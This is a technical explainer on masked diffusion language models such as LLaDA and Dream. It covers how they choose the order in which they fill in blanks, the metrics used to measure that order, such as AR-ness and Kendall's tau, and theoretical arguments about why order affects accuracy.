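# The order in which masked diffusion language models fill in their text

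## How a masked diffusion model fills in text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Most large language models are autoregressive, which means that they write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion language model instead starts from a row of blanks. It proposes a token for every blank at once, keeps some of the proposals, and repeats this until no blanks remain. It can therefore fill in later tokens before earlier ones, such as a full stop before the verb or the end of an answer before its beginning. Researchers can record this order and study it.

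### Training on hidden tokens

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens into a chain of next-token predictions:

$$p_\theta(x)=p_\theta(x^1)\cdot p_\theta(x^2\mid x^1)\cdot p_\theta(x^3\mid x^1,x^2)\cdots p_\theta(x^L\mid x^1,\dots,x^{L-1})$$

Each factor depends only on the tokens to its left. Masked diffusion drops that restriction. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the recipe behind LLaDA, the model that most studies of filling order examine. For each training text $x_0$ the program draws a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token, independently and with probability $t$, by a mask token M, a special vocabulary entry that stands for a blank. The network reads the damaged text $x_t$ and returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every blank. The loss counts only the blanks.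 With $B$ for the set of blank positions in $x_t$, it is the average, over all texts, values of $t$ and maskings, of

$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)$$

The weight $1/t$ gives lightly and heavily masked texts about the same total weight in the loss. In a text of 100 tokens, $t=0.1$ hides about ten tokens with a weight of 10 each, and $t=0.9$ hides about ninety with a weight of about 1.1 each, so the total is about 100 in both cases. This weighting also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which autoregressive training minimises directly. Masked diffusion models are trained at every level of masking, whereas older masked language models such as BERT hide a fixed share of each text and so are not trained on text that is almost entirely masked.

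The network can use context from both directions, but it learns only from predicting hidden tokens, which on average are half of the tokens in a text (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *LLaDA MoE v2*). Averaged over all possible masks, the loss equals that of a model that learns to write each text one token at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. The objective therefore favours no order. Any pattern in the order in which the model writes has to come from the training texts, the network (including the weights it started with), or the rule that picks which blanks to fill.

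### LLaDA and Dream

LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, has 8 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues trained the base model from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They then tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, hiding tokens only in the responses, to produce LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The two versions behave very differently under the same decoding rule, so it matters which one a study used.

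Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and continued training on 580 billion tokens with the masked objective. In an autoregressive network, the internal state at position $i$ predicts the token at position $i+1$. Dream keeps this shift, so it predicts each blank from the state of its left neighbour. The team also replaced the uniform weight $1/t$ with a separate weight for each blank, which is larger when there are more visible tokens and they are closer. Blanks beside visible text therefore count for more in training. Both choices make it plausible that Dream works outward from the prompt, and so from the left, more than LLaDA does, but this has to be confirmed by measurement.

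### Low-confidence remasking, step by step

Before generation starts, the user sets the number of steps $N$ and the length $L$ of the canvas, the row of blanks for the answer. In principle, the blanks to fill at each step should be chosen at random, because the masking in training was random. Nie and colleagues also tried a rule similar to the one in MaskGIT, a 2022 image generator, which favours the proposals to which the model assigns the highest probability. They call this rule low-confidence remasking, and it has become the standard. At step $k$, it works as follows.

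1. The network reads the prompt and the canvas and returns a distribution for every blank.
2. For each blank the program takes the most probable token as its proposal and notes that token's probability, the confidence.
3. Each position that already holds a token keeps it, and the program sets its confidence to 1.
4. The program ranks all positions by confidence, keeps the top $\lfloor Lk/N\rfloor$ and turns the others back into blanks.

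The paper's pseudocode has a small error on the last point. It blanks as many positions as should stay visible according to its own comment, so following it literally would erase the whole answer at the final step. The paper's main text gives the rule as stated here.

The rule's name is misleading because only proposals from the current step go back to blanks, and these were never part of the text. A proposal for a blank has a probability below 1, so a token from an earlier step outranks every new proposal and stays in place. Keeping a proposal therefore commits it, which means the token is fixed for the rest of decoding. The commitment order is the sequence in which positions receive their tokens.

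Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use clearer terms, calling the standard procedure unmasking and reserving remasking for methods that take back a committed token. Such methods have been added to LLaDA and Dream, but in the paper's tests with the usual settings, none meaningfully improved accuracy over plain unmasking. After one of them, WINO, remasked tokens, the model refilled most of those positions with the same token. The early choices may still have been poor, because the model had since filled in the surrounding text to fit them.

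The choice of rule affects accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the LLaDA base model answered 52.3 percent correctly when the program picked blanks at random and 64.7 percent with low-confidence remasking. The commitment order carries no information about the model under the random rule, and is worth studying only because the standard rule ties it to the model's own probabilities.

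### A six-blank example

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the program fills a canvas of six blanks in three steps, committing two tokens per step. The probabilities below are invented. EOS is the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer.

| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The, 0.62 | **The, 0.81** | fixed |
| 2 | capital, 0.41 | capital, 0.57 | **capital, 0.97** |
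| 3 | of, 0.33 | is, 0.64 | **is, 0.98** |
| 4 | Paris, 0.52 | **Paris, 0.86** | fixed |
| 5 | full stop, 0.71 | fixed | fixed |
| 6 | **EOS, 0.90** | fixed | fixed |

At the first step, EOS and the full stop have the two highest scores (0.90 and 0.71), so the program commits them and discards the other four proposals. The network's next input ends in a full stop and EOS, which leaves room for only four words, and its proposal for position 3 changes from "of" to "is". The score for "Paris" rises from 0.52 to 0.86 and that for "The" from 0.62 to 0.81, so the program commits both. The proposals for the last two blanks are then nearly certain. The finished answer is "The capital is Paris.", and nothing in it shows that the positions were filled in the order 6 and 5, then 4 and 1, then 3 and 2.

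Small differences in score can change the order. If the full stop had scored 0.60 at the first step, the model would have filled in "The" instead. Tokens filled in at the same step have no order among themselves, and the network chooses each one without the others as input. Filling several blanks at once can therefore produce tokens that are each likely alone but don't fit together.

In this procedure, only the canvas passes from one step to the next. The network does not receive $t$ as an input and keeps no record of its discarded proposals. "Paris" gains probability at step 2 because the network recomputes its predictions from the prompt, the full stop and EOS. The network would have to work out any plan for the answer again at each step, using the prompt and the tokens visible at that point.

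### Confidence, margin and entropy

Write $p_i(v)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at blank $i$, given the prompt and the current canvas. Three scores are in common use for ranking the blanks. Confidence is the probability of the best candidate:

$$c_i=\max_v p_i(v)$$

Margin is the lead of the best candidate $v_1$ over the runner-up $v_2$:

$$m_i=p_i(v_1)-p_i(v_2)$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the whole vocabulary:

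$$H_i=-\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

A program that ranks by confidence or margin fills the blanks with the highest scores first. With entropy it fills the lowest first.

The scores often agree, but not always. Suppose two candidates at one blank have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, and a third has the remaining 0.02. At another blank, the best candidate has 0.45 and fifty-five others have 0.01 each. The first blank ranks higher by confidence (0.50 against 0.45) and by entropy, where lower is better (about 0.78 against 2.89, in natural logarithms). The second ranks higher by margin (0.44 against 0.02), because no other candidate there is close to the best one. A near-tie between two synonyms looks fairly safe by entropy but very unsafe by margin. The recorded order therefore depends partly on which score is used.

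Methods also differ in how many tokens they commit per step. Low-confidence remasking commits a fixed number. Fast-dLLM, a popular alternative that Frković and colleagues use as their baseline, fills every blank whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and always fills at least the most confident one. If the program samples its proposals at random instead of taking the most probable token, confidence means the probability of the token drawn.

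### Padding with end-of-sequence tokens

LLaDA's instruction tuning uses padding to fit answers of different lengths onto a fixed-size canvas. Nie and colleagues grouped the training pairs into small batches and appended EOS tokens to the shorter pairs in each batch until all had the same length. If a 40-token answer shares a batch with a 200-token answer and their prompts are equally long, the shorter answer gains 160 EOS tokens. During training, the program hides these tokens like any others in the response, the network has to restore them, and they count toward the loss. When the model later writes an answer, the program deletes the EOS tokens from the output.

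This teaches the model to set the length of its answers by filling the unused part of the canvas with EOS. LLaDA-8B-Instruct does this fairly well, scoring 75.3, 73.8 and 75.3 percent on GSM8K with canvases of 256, 512 and 1,024 blanks. But the padding also makes EOS extremely common in the training responses, especially towards the right-hand end. The base model was not trained on this padding.

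When low-confidence remasking runs freely over the whole canvas, the instruct model produces far too many EOS tokens. Its GSM8K accuracy falls to 12.9 percent, compared with 72.0 percent when the program picks blanks at random. EOS overflow is the failure in which EOS tokens filled in early lead the model to fill in more of them to the left, which cuts the answer short.

### Block decoding

Nie and colleagues' remedy was block decoding, which they call semi-autoregressive remasking. The program divides the canvas into blocks of equal length and fills them from left to right, finishing each before starting the next. Within a block, it still uses low-confidence remasking. With blocks of 32 on a canvas of 512, the instruct model's accuracy rose from 12.9 to 73.8 percent. The base model's accuracy barely changed (64.7 percent without blocks, 64.4 with them).

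In the six-blank example, blocks of three would hold back EOS at position 6 until positions 1 to 3 were full, however high its score. Blocks of a single token would force strict left-to-right writing. Shorter blocks leave the model less freedom over the order, so we need to know the block length to interpret a recorded order. On a canvas of 256 tokens with blocks of 32, the usual length today, the division into blocks fixes the relative order of about 88 percent of all pairs of positions. With blocks of 8, it fixes about 97 percent. LLaDA's own evaluation used blocks of 8 for GSM8K, blocks of 32 for two programming tests, and an undivided canvas for several others, including the harder mathematics set MATH. A finding that LLaDA writes from left to right on GSM8K could therefore reflect the block length rather than the model.

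### The models in 2026

The LLaDA line has since split into models that each change some of these conventions. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted autoregressive models from Ant Group into diffusion models of 16 and 100 billion parameters instead of training from scratch. They treated the autoregressive model as a block model with blocks of one token, enlarged the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, and then shrank them to a small size, such as 32, so that the finished models would write in short blocks.

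Their successors can also change tokens they have already filled in. In *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the program overwrites a visible token whenever the model's most probable token for that position is a different one and its probability is above a set threshold. It can return to earlier blocks to do so. Ant released LLaDA2.2 on 27 July 2026 (Yicai, *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2*, 2026). According to its model card, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, it adds control tokens that insert and delete. To define the fill order for such models, one would have to decide whether the first or the last token at a position counts, and insertions may shift the positions themselves.

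Another branch stays closer to the original. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes iLLaDA, which was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and has the same size, objective and low-confidence remasking as LLaDA. However, it drops the padding. Each training response ends in a single EOS, and during generation the program adds new blocks until a stop token appears. iLLaDA also performs much better, scoring 89.0 percent on GSM8K against 77.5 percent for LLaDA in the same comparison. LLaDA MoE v2 followed in August 2026, trained from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens. It has 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token.

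Research on decoding has mostly stayed with the older pair, LLaDA and Dream. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) says that LLaDA became the default model to study because it is open. In October 2026, *Balance-Aware Pivot Selection for Parallel Diffusion LLM Decoding* (2026) still tested on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream, partly for continuity with earlier work and partly because only one of them was trained from scratch. Both models also suit the study of order because, under the standard rule, each position receives its token once and keeps it.

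Does the order in which a masked diffusion model fills in text show a plan for the whole text, or only which tokens are easy to predict from what is already visible?

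## How the order of filling in is measured

A recorded decoding run lists positions in the order the program committed them. Here $p_t$ is the position the program commits at step $t$, and $d_i$ is the step at which it commits position $i$. Researchers reduce these lists to scores to compare models, but the same run can look nearly random by one score and mostly left to right by another.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose the program again writes "The capital is Paris." on a canvas of six blanks, but now commits to one token per step, filling the blanks in the order 6, 1, 2, 5, 3, 4.

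| Position $i$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | capital | is | Paris | full stop | EOS |
| Step $d_i$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

### Local and global AR-ness

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuCoder*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model for code, introduced the two scores that gave AR-ness its name. Local AR-ness@$k$ is the share of steps that continue a run, meaning that the new position comes directly after the $k$ positions committed just before it. Hou and Kwok (2026), in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, restate it in symbols. With $T$ steps, and a bracket that equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, it is

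$$\text{local@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\{p_{t-1},\dots,p_{t-k}\}=\{p_t-1,\dots,p_t-k\}\big]$$

At $k=1$, a step passes if it fills the position immediately to the right of the one filled before it. In the example, only step 3 (from position 1 to 2) and step 6 (from 3 to 4) pass, so the score is 2/6. The score usually falls as $k$ grows because longer runs are rarer, and in this example it is 0 at $k=2$.

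The formula leaves open how to score the first $k$ steps, which have too few predecessors, and the example counts them as failures. This hardly matters on a canvas of 512. But Hou and Kwok average the score over blocks of 32, and if the count restarts in each block, even strict left-to-right order scores only 31/32 at $k=1$ and 28/32 at $k=4$. The formula also ignores the order in which the earlier positions were filled, because it compares sets. Filling positions 2, 1 and 3 in that order therefore passes at $k=2$, though it would fail under the wording of Gong and colleagues, which requires a "strictly increasing consecutive sequence".

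Global AR-ness@$k$ is the share of steps at which the program picks one of the $k$ leftmost blanks. With $M_{t-1}$ for the set of blanks just before step $t$,

$$\text{global@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[p_t\in\text{the }k\text{ leftmost positions of }M_{t-1}\big]$$

In the example, the program fills the leftmost blank at steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, so its score at $k=1$ is 4/6. The score does not depend on how far the program jumps. Steps 1 and 4 each count as one failure, although the program fills a position five places past the leftmost blank at step 1 and only two places past it at step 4.

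Strict left-to-right order scores 1 on global AR-ness, while a random order has an expected score above 0. When $m$ blanks remain, a random pick is the leftmost one with probability $1/m$, so the expected score at $k=1$ on a canvas of length $L$ is $(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1L)/L$. That is about 0.02 for an undivided canvas of length 256 and 0.13 for one of length 32.

### Pairwise scores and Kendall's τ

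Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, use the words "local" and "global" for different quantities. Their paper adapts autoregressive models that mix attention with recurrent layers, which read only from left to right, and they wanted to know whether the results would still decode out of order. They compare pairs of positions and ask which one the program committed first. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the left position comes first and $D$ the number in which the right one does. Let $C_1$ and $D_1$ be the same two counts for adjacent positions only. The scores are then

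$$\mathrm{ARL}=\frac{C_1}{C_1+D_1},\qquad \mathrm{ARG}=\frac{C}{C+D}$$

ARL is the fraction of adjacent pairs filled in from left to right, and ARG is the same fraction over all pairs. Both leave out ties, which are pairs committed in the same step. Strict left-to-right order scores 1 and random order scores 0.5. In the example, the left neighbour was filled in first in three of the five adjacent pairs, so ARL is 3/5. Eight of all fifteen pairs are in left-to-right order, so ARG is 8/15.

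ARL is less strict than local AR-ness@1 because it does not require two neighbouring tokens to be filled in one directly after the other. The two measures also have different random baselines, so a local score of 0.6 is only slightly above random by the pairwise definition but far above random by the definition in *DiffuCoder*.

ARL and ARG can differ widely on the same run. If a program fills a canvas of 256 positions in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, ARG is 0.996 because almost every distant pair is in order, but ARL is 0.50, the same as for a random order.

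Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation. For $n$ positions, and with $C$ and $D$ as above,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

τ is 1 for strict left-to-right order, about 0 for random order and −1 for strict right-to-left order. The example has $C=8$ and $D=7$, so τ is 1/15.

Kendall's τ and ARG count the same pairs. Without ties, $C+D=n(n-1)/2$. Then $C$ makes up a share ARG of all pairs and $D$ a share $1-\mathrm{ARG}$, and so

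$$\tau=\mathrm{ARG}-(1-\mathrm{ARG})=2\,\mathrm{ARG}-1$$

In the example, τ is $2\times 8/15-1=1/15$. The formula makes figures from different papers comparable. Xue and colleagues report global scores of 0.884 to 0.967 for four models on programming problems, which correspond to a τ between 0.77 and 0.93. AR-ness@$k$ can't be converted to τ, because runs with the same τ can have very different AR-ness.

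### Averages by token class

None of these scores depends on what the tokens are. Wang, Devasier and Li (2026), in *What Gets Unmasked First?*, look at this instead, on a task where the model turns a small graph of facts into sentences. They sort the tokens into classes such as entity names, stop words (very common words like "the") and punctuation. To pool answers of different lengths, they rescale the steps so that the first is 0 and the last is 1. For a class $c$ with $|c|$ tokens, the mean normalised commitment step is

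$$\bar d_c=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{d_i-1}{T-1}$$

In the example, "capital" and "Paris" average 0.7, "The" and "is" average 0.5, and the two structural tokens average 0.3, so the structural tokens seem to be filled in first.

Such an average reflects both the kind of token and where it usually appears. Full stops come at the ends of sentences, so a model that writes from left to right also produces them late. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on LLaMA 3.3, an autoregressive model, whose punctuation averages 0.609. Only a difference from this baseline is evidence about diffusion. They also fit a line to the histogram of steps for each class, where a negative slope means that the class is concentrated in the early steps. A class with one early cluster and one late cluster could still have an unremarkable slope and mean.

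What a ranking by "step" shows also depends on how the paper defines the word. Zhong and colleagues rank parts of speech by average "local step" and interpret the ranking as a decoding order, but their caption defines the local step as a token's position index inside its block. If they computed it that way, the ranking shows where nouns and adjectives appear in a block, not when the model filled them in.

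### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows the order in more detail than a single score. Hou and Kwok decode blocks of 32 tokens in 32 steps and plot how often the model fills in each position at each step. Strict left-to-right order would put every token on the diagonal. They summarise the heatmap by the share of tokens on the diagonal and the share within two places of it. For LLaDA, these shares are 0.27 and 0.70, compared with 0.03 and 0.15 for a random order.

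A heatmap pools many blocks, so a faint diagonal may mean that every block strays a little from left-to-right order, or that some blocks follow it strictly while others jump between positions. A plot of a single run, with one dot per commitment, avoids this ambiguity but covers only one answer.

### Whether to count EOS

So far the example has treated EOS like any other token. Removing it leaves five positions, filled in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, and raises every score.

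| Measure | With EOS | Without EOS | Random order, long canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local AR-ness@1 | 2/6 | 2/5 | near 0 |
| Global AR-ness@1 | 4/6 | 4/5 | near 0 |
| ARL | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| ARG | 8/15 | 8/10 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's τ | 1/15 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share on the diagonal | 0 | 2/5 | near 0 |

With EOS, τ is 0.07, which could be mistaken for a random order. Without it, τ is 0.6, a clear left-to-right tendency. The words and the full stop are filled in in the same order in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from one token. The diagonal is just as sensitive, because an EOS at step 1 delays everything after it by one step and moves "The" and "capital" off the diagonal. Removing EOS also changes the ranking of classes. With the steps rescaled for five tokens, the full stop averages 0.5 and now comes after "The" and "is", which average 0.375.

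On a real canvas the effect can be much larger. Suppose an answer takes up 50 tokens of a 256-token canvas, and the program writes it strictly from left to right. If the program commits the 206 EOS tokens after the answer, also from left to right, τ is 1. If it commits them before the answer, τ is 0.37. If it commits them before the answer and from right to left, τ is −0.92. About 96 percent of the pairs include at least one EOS, so τ depends mostly on when and in what order the program commits the padding.

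Canvas length matters because padding affects the measured order. Xue and colleagues chose 256 positions for their programming problems because the solutions are short and a longer canvas "would mostly measure padding". Gong and colleagues used 512 for theirs. Dividing the canvas into blocks confines the effect of padding but doesn't remove it, and Zhong and colleagues attribute a drop in τ in the final block to early EOS tokens.

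A study of when the length of an answer is set has to count end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens, because an early EOS limits that length. To measure the order in which a sentence is filled in, it is better to score only the positions before the first EOS in the finished text. Reporting both figures would make papers easier to compare.

### Block length

A score computed over the whole canvas includes the part of the order that block decoding imposes. With 256 positions and blocks of 32, a program that picks at random inside each block still gets a τ of 0.88, and one that fills every block from right to left gets 0.76. When τ is computed within each block, the same two programs score about 0 and exactly −1. Block decoding inflates global AR-ness@1 less, because that metric depends only on the leftmost blank. That blank always lies in the current block, though, so the random baseline still rises from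 0.02 without blocks to 0.13.

Differences in decoding settings can distort comparisons between models. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) compare LLaDA with Dream by global AR-ness@1. They decode LLaDA in blocks, because its answers to mathematical problems get much worse under unrestricted random order, but they decode Dream without this restriction. LLaDA still scores lower (0.73 against 0.92). Because the blocks are filled in from left to right, they probably raise LLaDA's score and hide part of the gap.

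### Temperature and the ranking rule

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. In an autoregressive model it affects only which token comes next, but in a diffusion model it can also change which blank is filled next. If the model samples an unlikely token for a blank beside the prompt, LLaDA's rule gives that blank a low score, and a blank further right may be filled first. Gong and colleagues found that AR-ness fell substantially when they raised DiffuCoder's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. They also note that LLaDA ranks blanks by log-probability and Dream by negative entropy. Comparing the two at their default settings therefore changes both the model and the ranking rule.

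### Several commitments in one step

AR-ness assumes that the model commits one token per step. Gong and colleagues decoded this way, with 512 steps for 512 positions, but faster decoders commit several tokens at once. To score such a run, one has to choose an order for the tokens committed in the same step. If the program in the example commits positions 3 and 4 together, global AR-ness@1 is 4/6 when 3 comes before 4 in the list and 3/6 when 4 comes first. Li and colleagues apply the score to the threshold method Fast-dLLM and find it more autoregressive than plain decoding. Their formula is written for one position per step, so the size of that difference depends on how they ordered tokens committed together.

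Zhong and colleagues object that AR-ness depends on the choice of $k$ and that it mixes the order of decoding with its parallelism, the number of tokens decoded per step. The objection about $k$ is sound. Suppose a model fills a block of 32 tokens from left to right but leaves position 1 until last. At every step except the last, it fills the second blank from the left, so global AR-ness is 0.03 at $k=1$ and 1 at $k=2$. Kendall's τ, which has no such setting, is 0.875. The objection about parallelism applies to later uses of the score on parallel decoders, but not to the original measurements, in which no two tokens were filled in at the same step.

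To address this, they report τ alongside the average finalization parallelism, which is the number of tokens divided by the number of steps that commit at least one token. An autoregressive model scores 1, and a model that fills $n$ blanks in a single step scores $n$.

The separation is incomplete, however, because their τ also depends on parallelism. Tied pairs add nothing to $C$ or $D$ but stay in the denominator. If a share $u$ of all pairs is tied, the conversion becomes

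$$\tau=(1-u)(2\,\mathrm{ARG}-1)$$

Filling a block of 32 tokens from left to right in groups of four gives a τ of 0.90. Groups of eight give 0.77, groups of sixteen give 0.52, and filling the whole block in one step gives 0. ARG, which drops the ties, is 1 in the first three cases and undefined in the last. Zhong and colleagues report that when a model starts repeating itself, parallelism rises to five to seven times its normal level and τ drops to nearly zero. At least part of that drop comes from the added ties, whatever the order of the remaining pairs.

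## What theory says about order

If a model's probabilities were exact and the program sampled one token at a time, the order would make no difference to the texts it produced. This follows from the chain rule of probability, which works for any order and not only for the left-to-right one that autoregressive models use. If the program fills position $\pi(t)$ at step $t$, then

$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p\big(x^{\pi(t)}\mid x^{\pi(1)},\dots,x^{\pi(t-1)}\big)$$

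### Two blanks, two orders

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025), a study of what goes wrong when a model fills several blanks at once, uses the city names "New York" and "Mexico City" as an example. Suppose a sentence has two blanks for the name of a city. This version of the example adds "New Delhi" as a third possibility, and its probabilities are invented.

| Completion | Exact probability | Left blank first | Right blank first | Both at once |
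|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 0.40 | 0.40 × 1 | 0.40 × 1 | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 |
| New York | 0.35 | 0.60 × 0.58 | 0.35 × 1 | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 |
| New Delhi | 0.25 | 0.60 × 0.42 | 0.25 × 1 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Any other pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

If the program fills the left position first, it draws "New" with probability 0.60 and then "York" with probability 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. If it fills the right position first, it draws "York" with probability 0.35 and then "New" with probability 1. Either order produces "New York" with probability 0.35.

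The program may use the tokens it has already filled in to choose the next blank, but not the token it is about to put there. Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* that low-confidence remasking breaks this condition when the temperature is above zero, because it draws a proposed token for every blank before choosing which blank to fill.

The result also depends on sampling. If the program always takes the most probable token, starting on the left gives "New York" and starting on the right gives "Mexico City", even though every probability is exact. Low-confidence remasking would start with "New", the most confident proposal, and so miss the most probable completion. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) notes that neither masked diffusion models nor autoregressive models are guaranteed to find the most probable text.

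The invariance applies to the finished texts, not to the order in which a confidence rule fills them. Some blanks are easier to predict than others, even for an exact model, so the recorded order could still show a strong pattern.

### When the probabilities are inexact

A masked model learns each prediction separately, and nothing forces the predictions to fit a single distribution over whole texts. Each order still defines a proper distribution, as *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) explains, but the distributions may differ. Suppose the model gives "York" a probability of 0.50 after "New" instead of the correct 0.58, and gets everything else right. Filling in the left word first then produces "New York" with probability 0.30, while filling in the right word first still produces it with probability 0.35.

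Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, measures this disagreement by the logarithm of the ratio. Let $q$ be the model's probability given the visible text, $a$ a token at one blank and $b$ a token at another. Then

$$C(a,b)=\log\frac{q(a)\,q(b\mid a)}{q(b)\,q(a\mid b)}$$

In the example this is $\log(0.30/0.35)$, or about −0.15. Swapping neighbouring steps can turn any order into any other, and the total disagreement between the two orders is the sum of these terms over the swaps. With exact probabilities every term is zero. An exact model of English could therefore sample its sentences backwards and produce the same texts, so the direction of language can't make order matter by itself.

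Kim also shows what makes one order better than another. Write $D(p\,\|\,q)$ for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions agree. When the model scores real text in order $\pi$, its average loss is

$$H(X)+\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid\text{context}_t)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid\text{context}_t)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H(X)$ of the text is the same for every order, so the best order is the one that gives the model the contexts in which it predicts most accurately. If the model is most accurate when it sees an unbroken stretch of text on the left, the best order is left to right. Kim offers this as a possible reason for the drift towards left-to-right decoding, but does not measure it.

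### Hard fill-in problems

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which gave the theory of order its main argument, provides some evidence for such differences in accuracy. A single masked diffusion model scoring ordinary text had a loss of 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in orders fairly close to left to right, and 3.245 in random orders. These differences are small, but a model with exact predictions would have the same loss in every order.

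Masked diffusion models have to learn far more prediction problems than autoregressive models do. An autoregressive model learns one prediction per position, so a text of six tokens gives six problems. A masked model has to predict each hidden token under every possible pattern of blanks in the rest of the text, which gives $6\times2^5=192$ problems for the same six tokens. For 256 tokens the number is about $10^{79}$, and no training run can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

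Some of these problems are also hard in a stronger sense. The paper considers data generated by a program that first draws "latent" tokens independently at random, then computes "observation" tokens from them. In that order, every prediction is easy. But if the latent tokens are hidden and some observations are visible, the model has to infer the latent tokens from the observations. An extreme case is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert.

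Kim and colleagues give less contrived examples, one of which amounts to colouring a graph. Each latent token is one of five colours, and each observation records whether two of the tokens differ. Known algorithms recover the colours well when many observations are visible, but when few are visible, there is too little information to recover them. In between, when each token has been compared with about 13 to 16 others on average, the observations contain useful information about the colours, but no fast algorithm is expected to extract it. The proof that masked training involves such problems with substantial probability relies on a conjecture from statistical physics. It also covers only data built in this way, so it does not show that ordinary prose contains intractable blanks.

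The evidence for prose is experimental. The team trained transformers to predict text of about 1,000 tokens in various fixed orders. Models trained on random orders fitted the text worse than left-to-right models with the same training compute, and the gap shrank as the order came closer to left to right. This shows that some orders are harder to learn, but not that they are intractable.

A decoder doesn't have to solve every prediction problem the model is trained on, because each token it fills in changes the problems that remain. In the colouring example, a decoder that fills in the latent tokens first never has to infer them from the observations. The paper's central claim is that the model's own probabilities are a good enough guide to such an order.

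The team tested this on data in which each observation records whether three binary latent tokens are not all equal. With 25 latent tokens and 275 observations, the model got 78 percent of the observations right when it filled positions in random order and 94 percent when it chose them by certainty. With 100 latent tokens and 200 observations, the figures were 63 and 89 percent. Guessing "not all equal" every time would score 75 percent. The network was the same for both orders, so the gain came entirely from the order. The measure of certainty also matters, since ranking positions by margin worked far better on Sudoku than ranking them by confidence.

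### Easy tokens first

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, ask why taking the easy tokens first should help in general. While it decodes, a model works from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake changes the context of every later prediction. Let $e_t$ be the expected error at step $t$ and $H_t$ the entropy of the blank that the program fills at that step. The paper assumes that

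$$e_t\le\alpha H_t+\lambda\,(e_1+\dots+e_{t-1})+b$$

Here $\alpha$ says how strongly uncertainty leads to error, $\lambda$ says how strongly earlier errors carry over, and $b$ covers the rest. Adding up the steps gives a limit on the total error over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\le\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\lambda)^{T-t}H_t+\text{constant}$$

The weight $(1+\lambda)^{T-t}$ is largest at the first step, so uncertainty costs most when the program faces it early.

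The left blank has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the right one 1.56 bits. Filling the left blank first leaves an average of 0.59 bits for the right one, while filling the right blank first leaves none for the left. Both orders add up to 1.56 bits, as the chain rule requires, so a program can postpone uncertainty but can't reduce the total. If $\lambda=0$, the two orders have the same limit. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the weighted sum is 1.66 for easy-first order, which starts on the left, and 1.71 for the other. With $\lambda=0.5$, the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.29, so in this sense easy-first order helps more when the model's errors do more damage.

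The advantage thus depends on $\lambda$ being above zero, which is the least supported part of the assumption. Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing a small autoregressive model with a larger one from the same family on 200-token continuations. The small model differed more from the large one where the large one was more uncertain, but a fit that included past errors explained only 26 percent of the variation. They describe the effect of earlier errors as secondary. The limit is also very loose on long texts, since with $\lambda=0.1$ and 256 steps the first weight is about 36 billion times the last.

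Their experiments on ten-digit addition give more direct support. Carries move from right to left, so the rightmost digits are easier. Direction hardly mattered for autoregressive models that were nearly perfect, but weaker ones did much better from right to left. Across four settings, LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 89 to 99 percent with low-confidence remasking and 69 to 84 percent when filling in digits from left to right.

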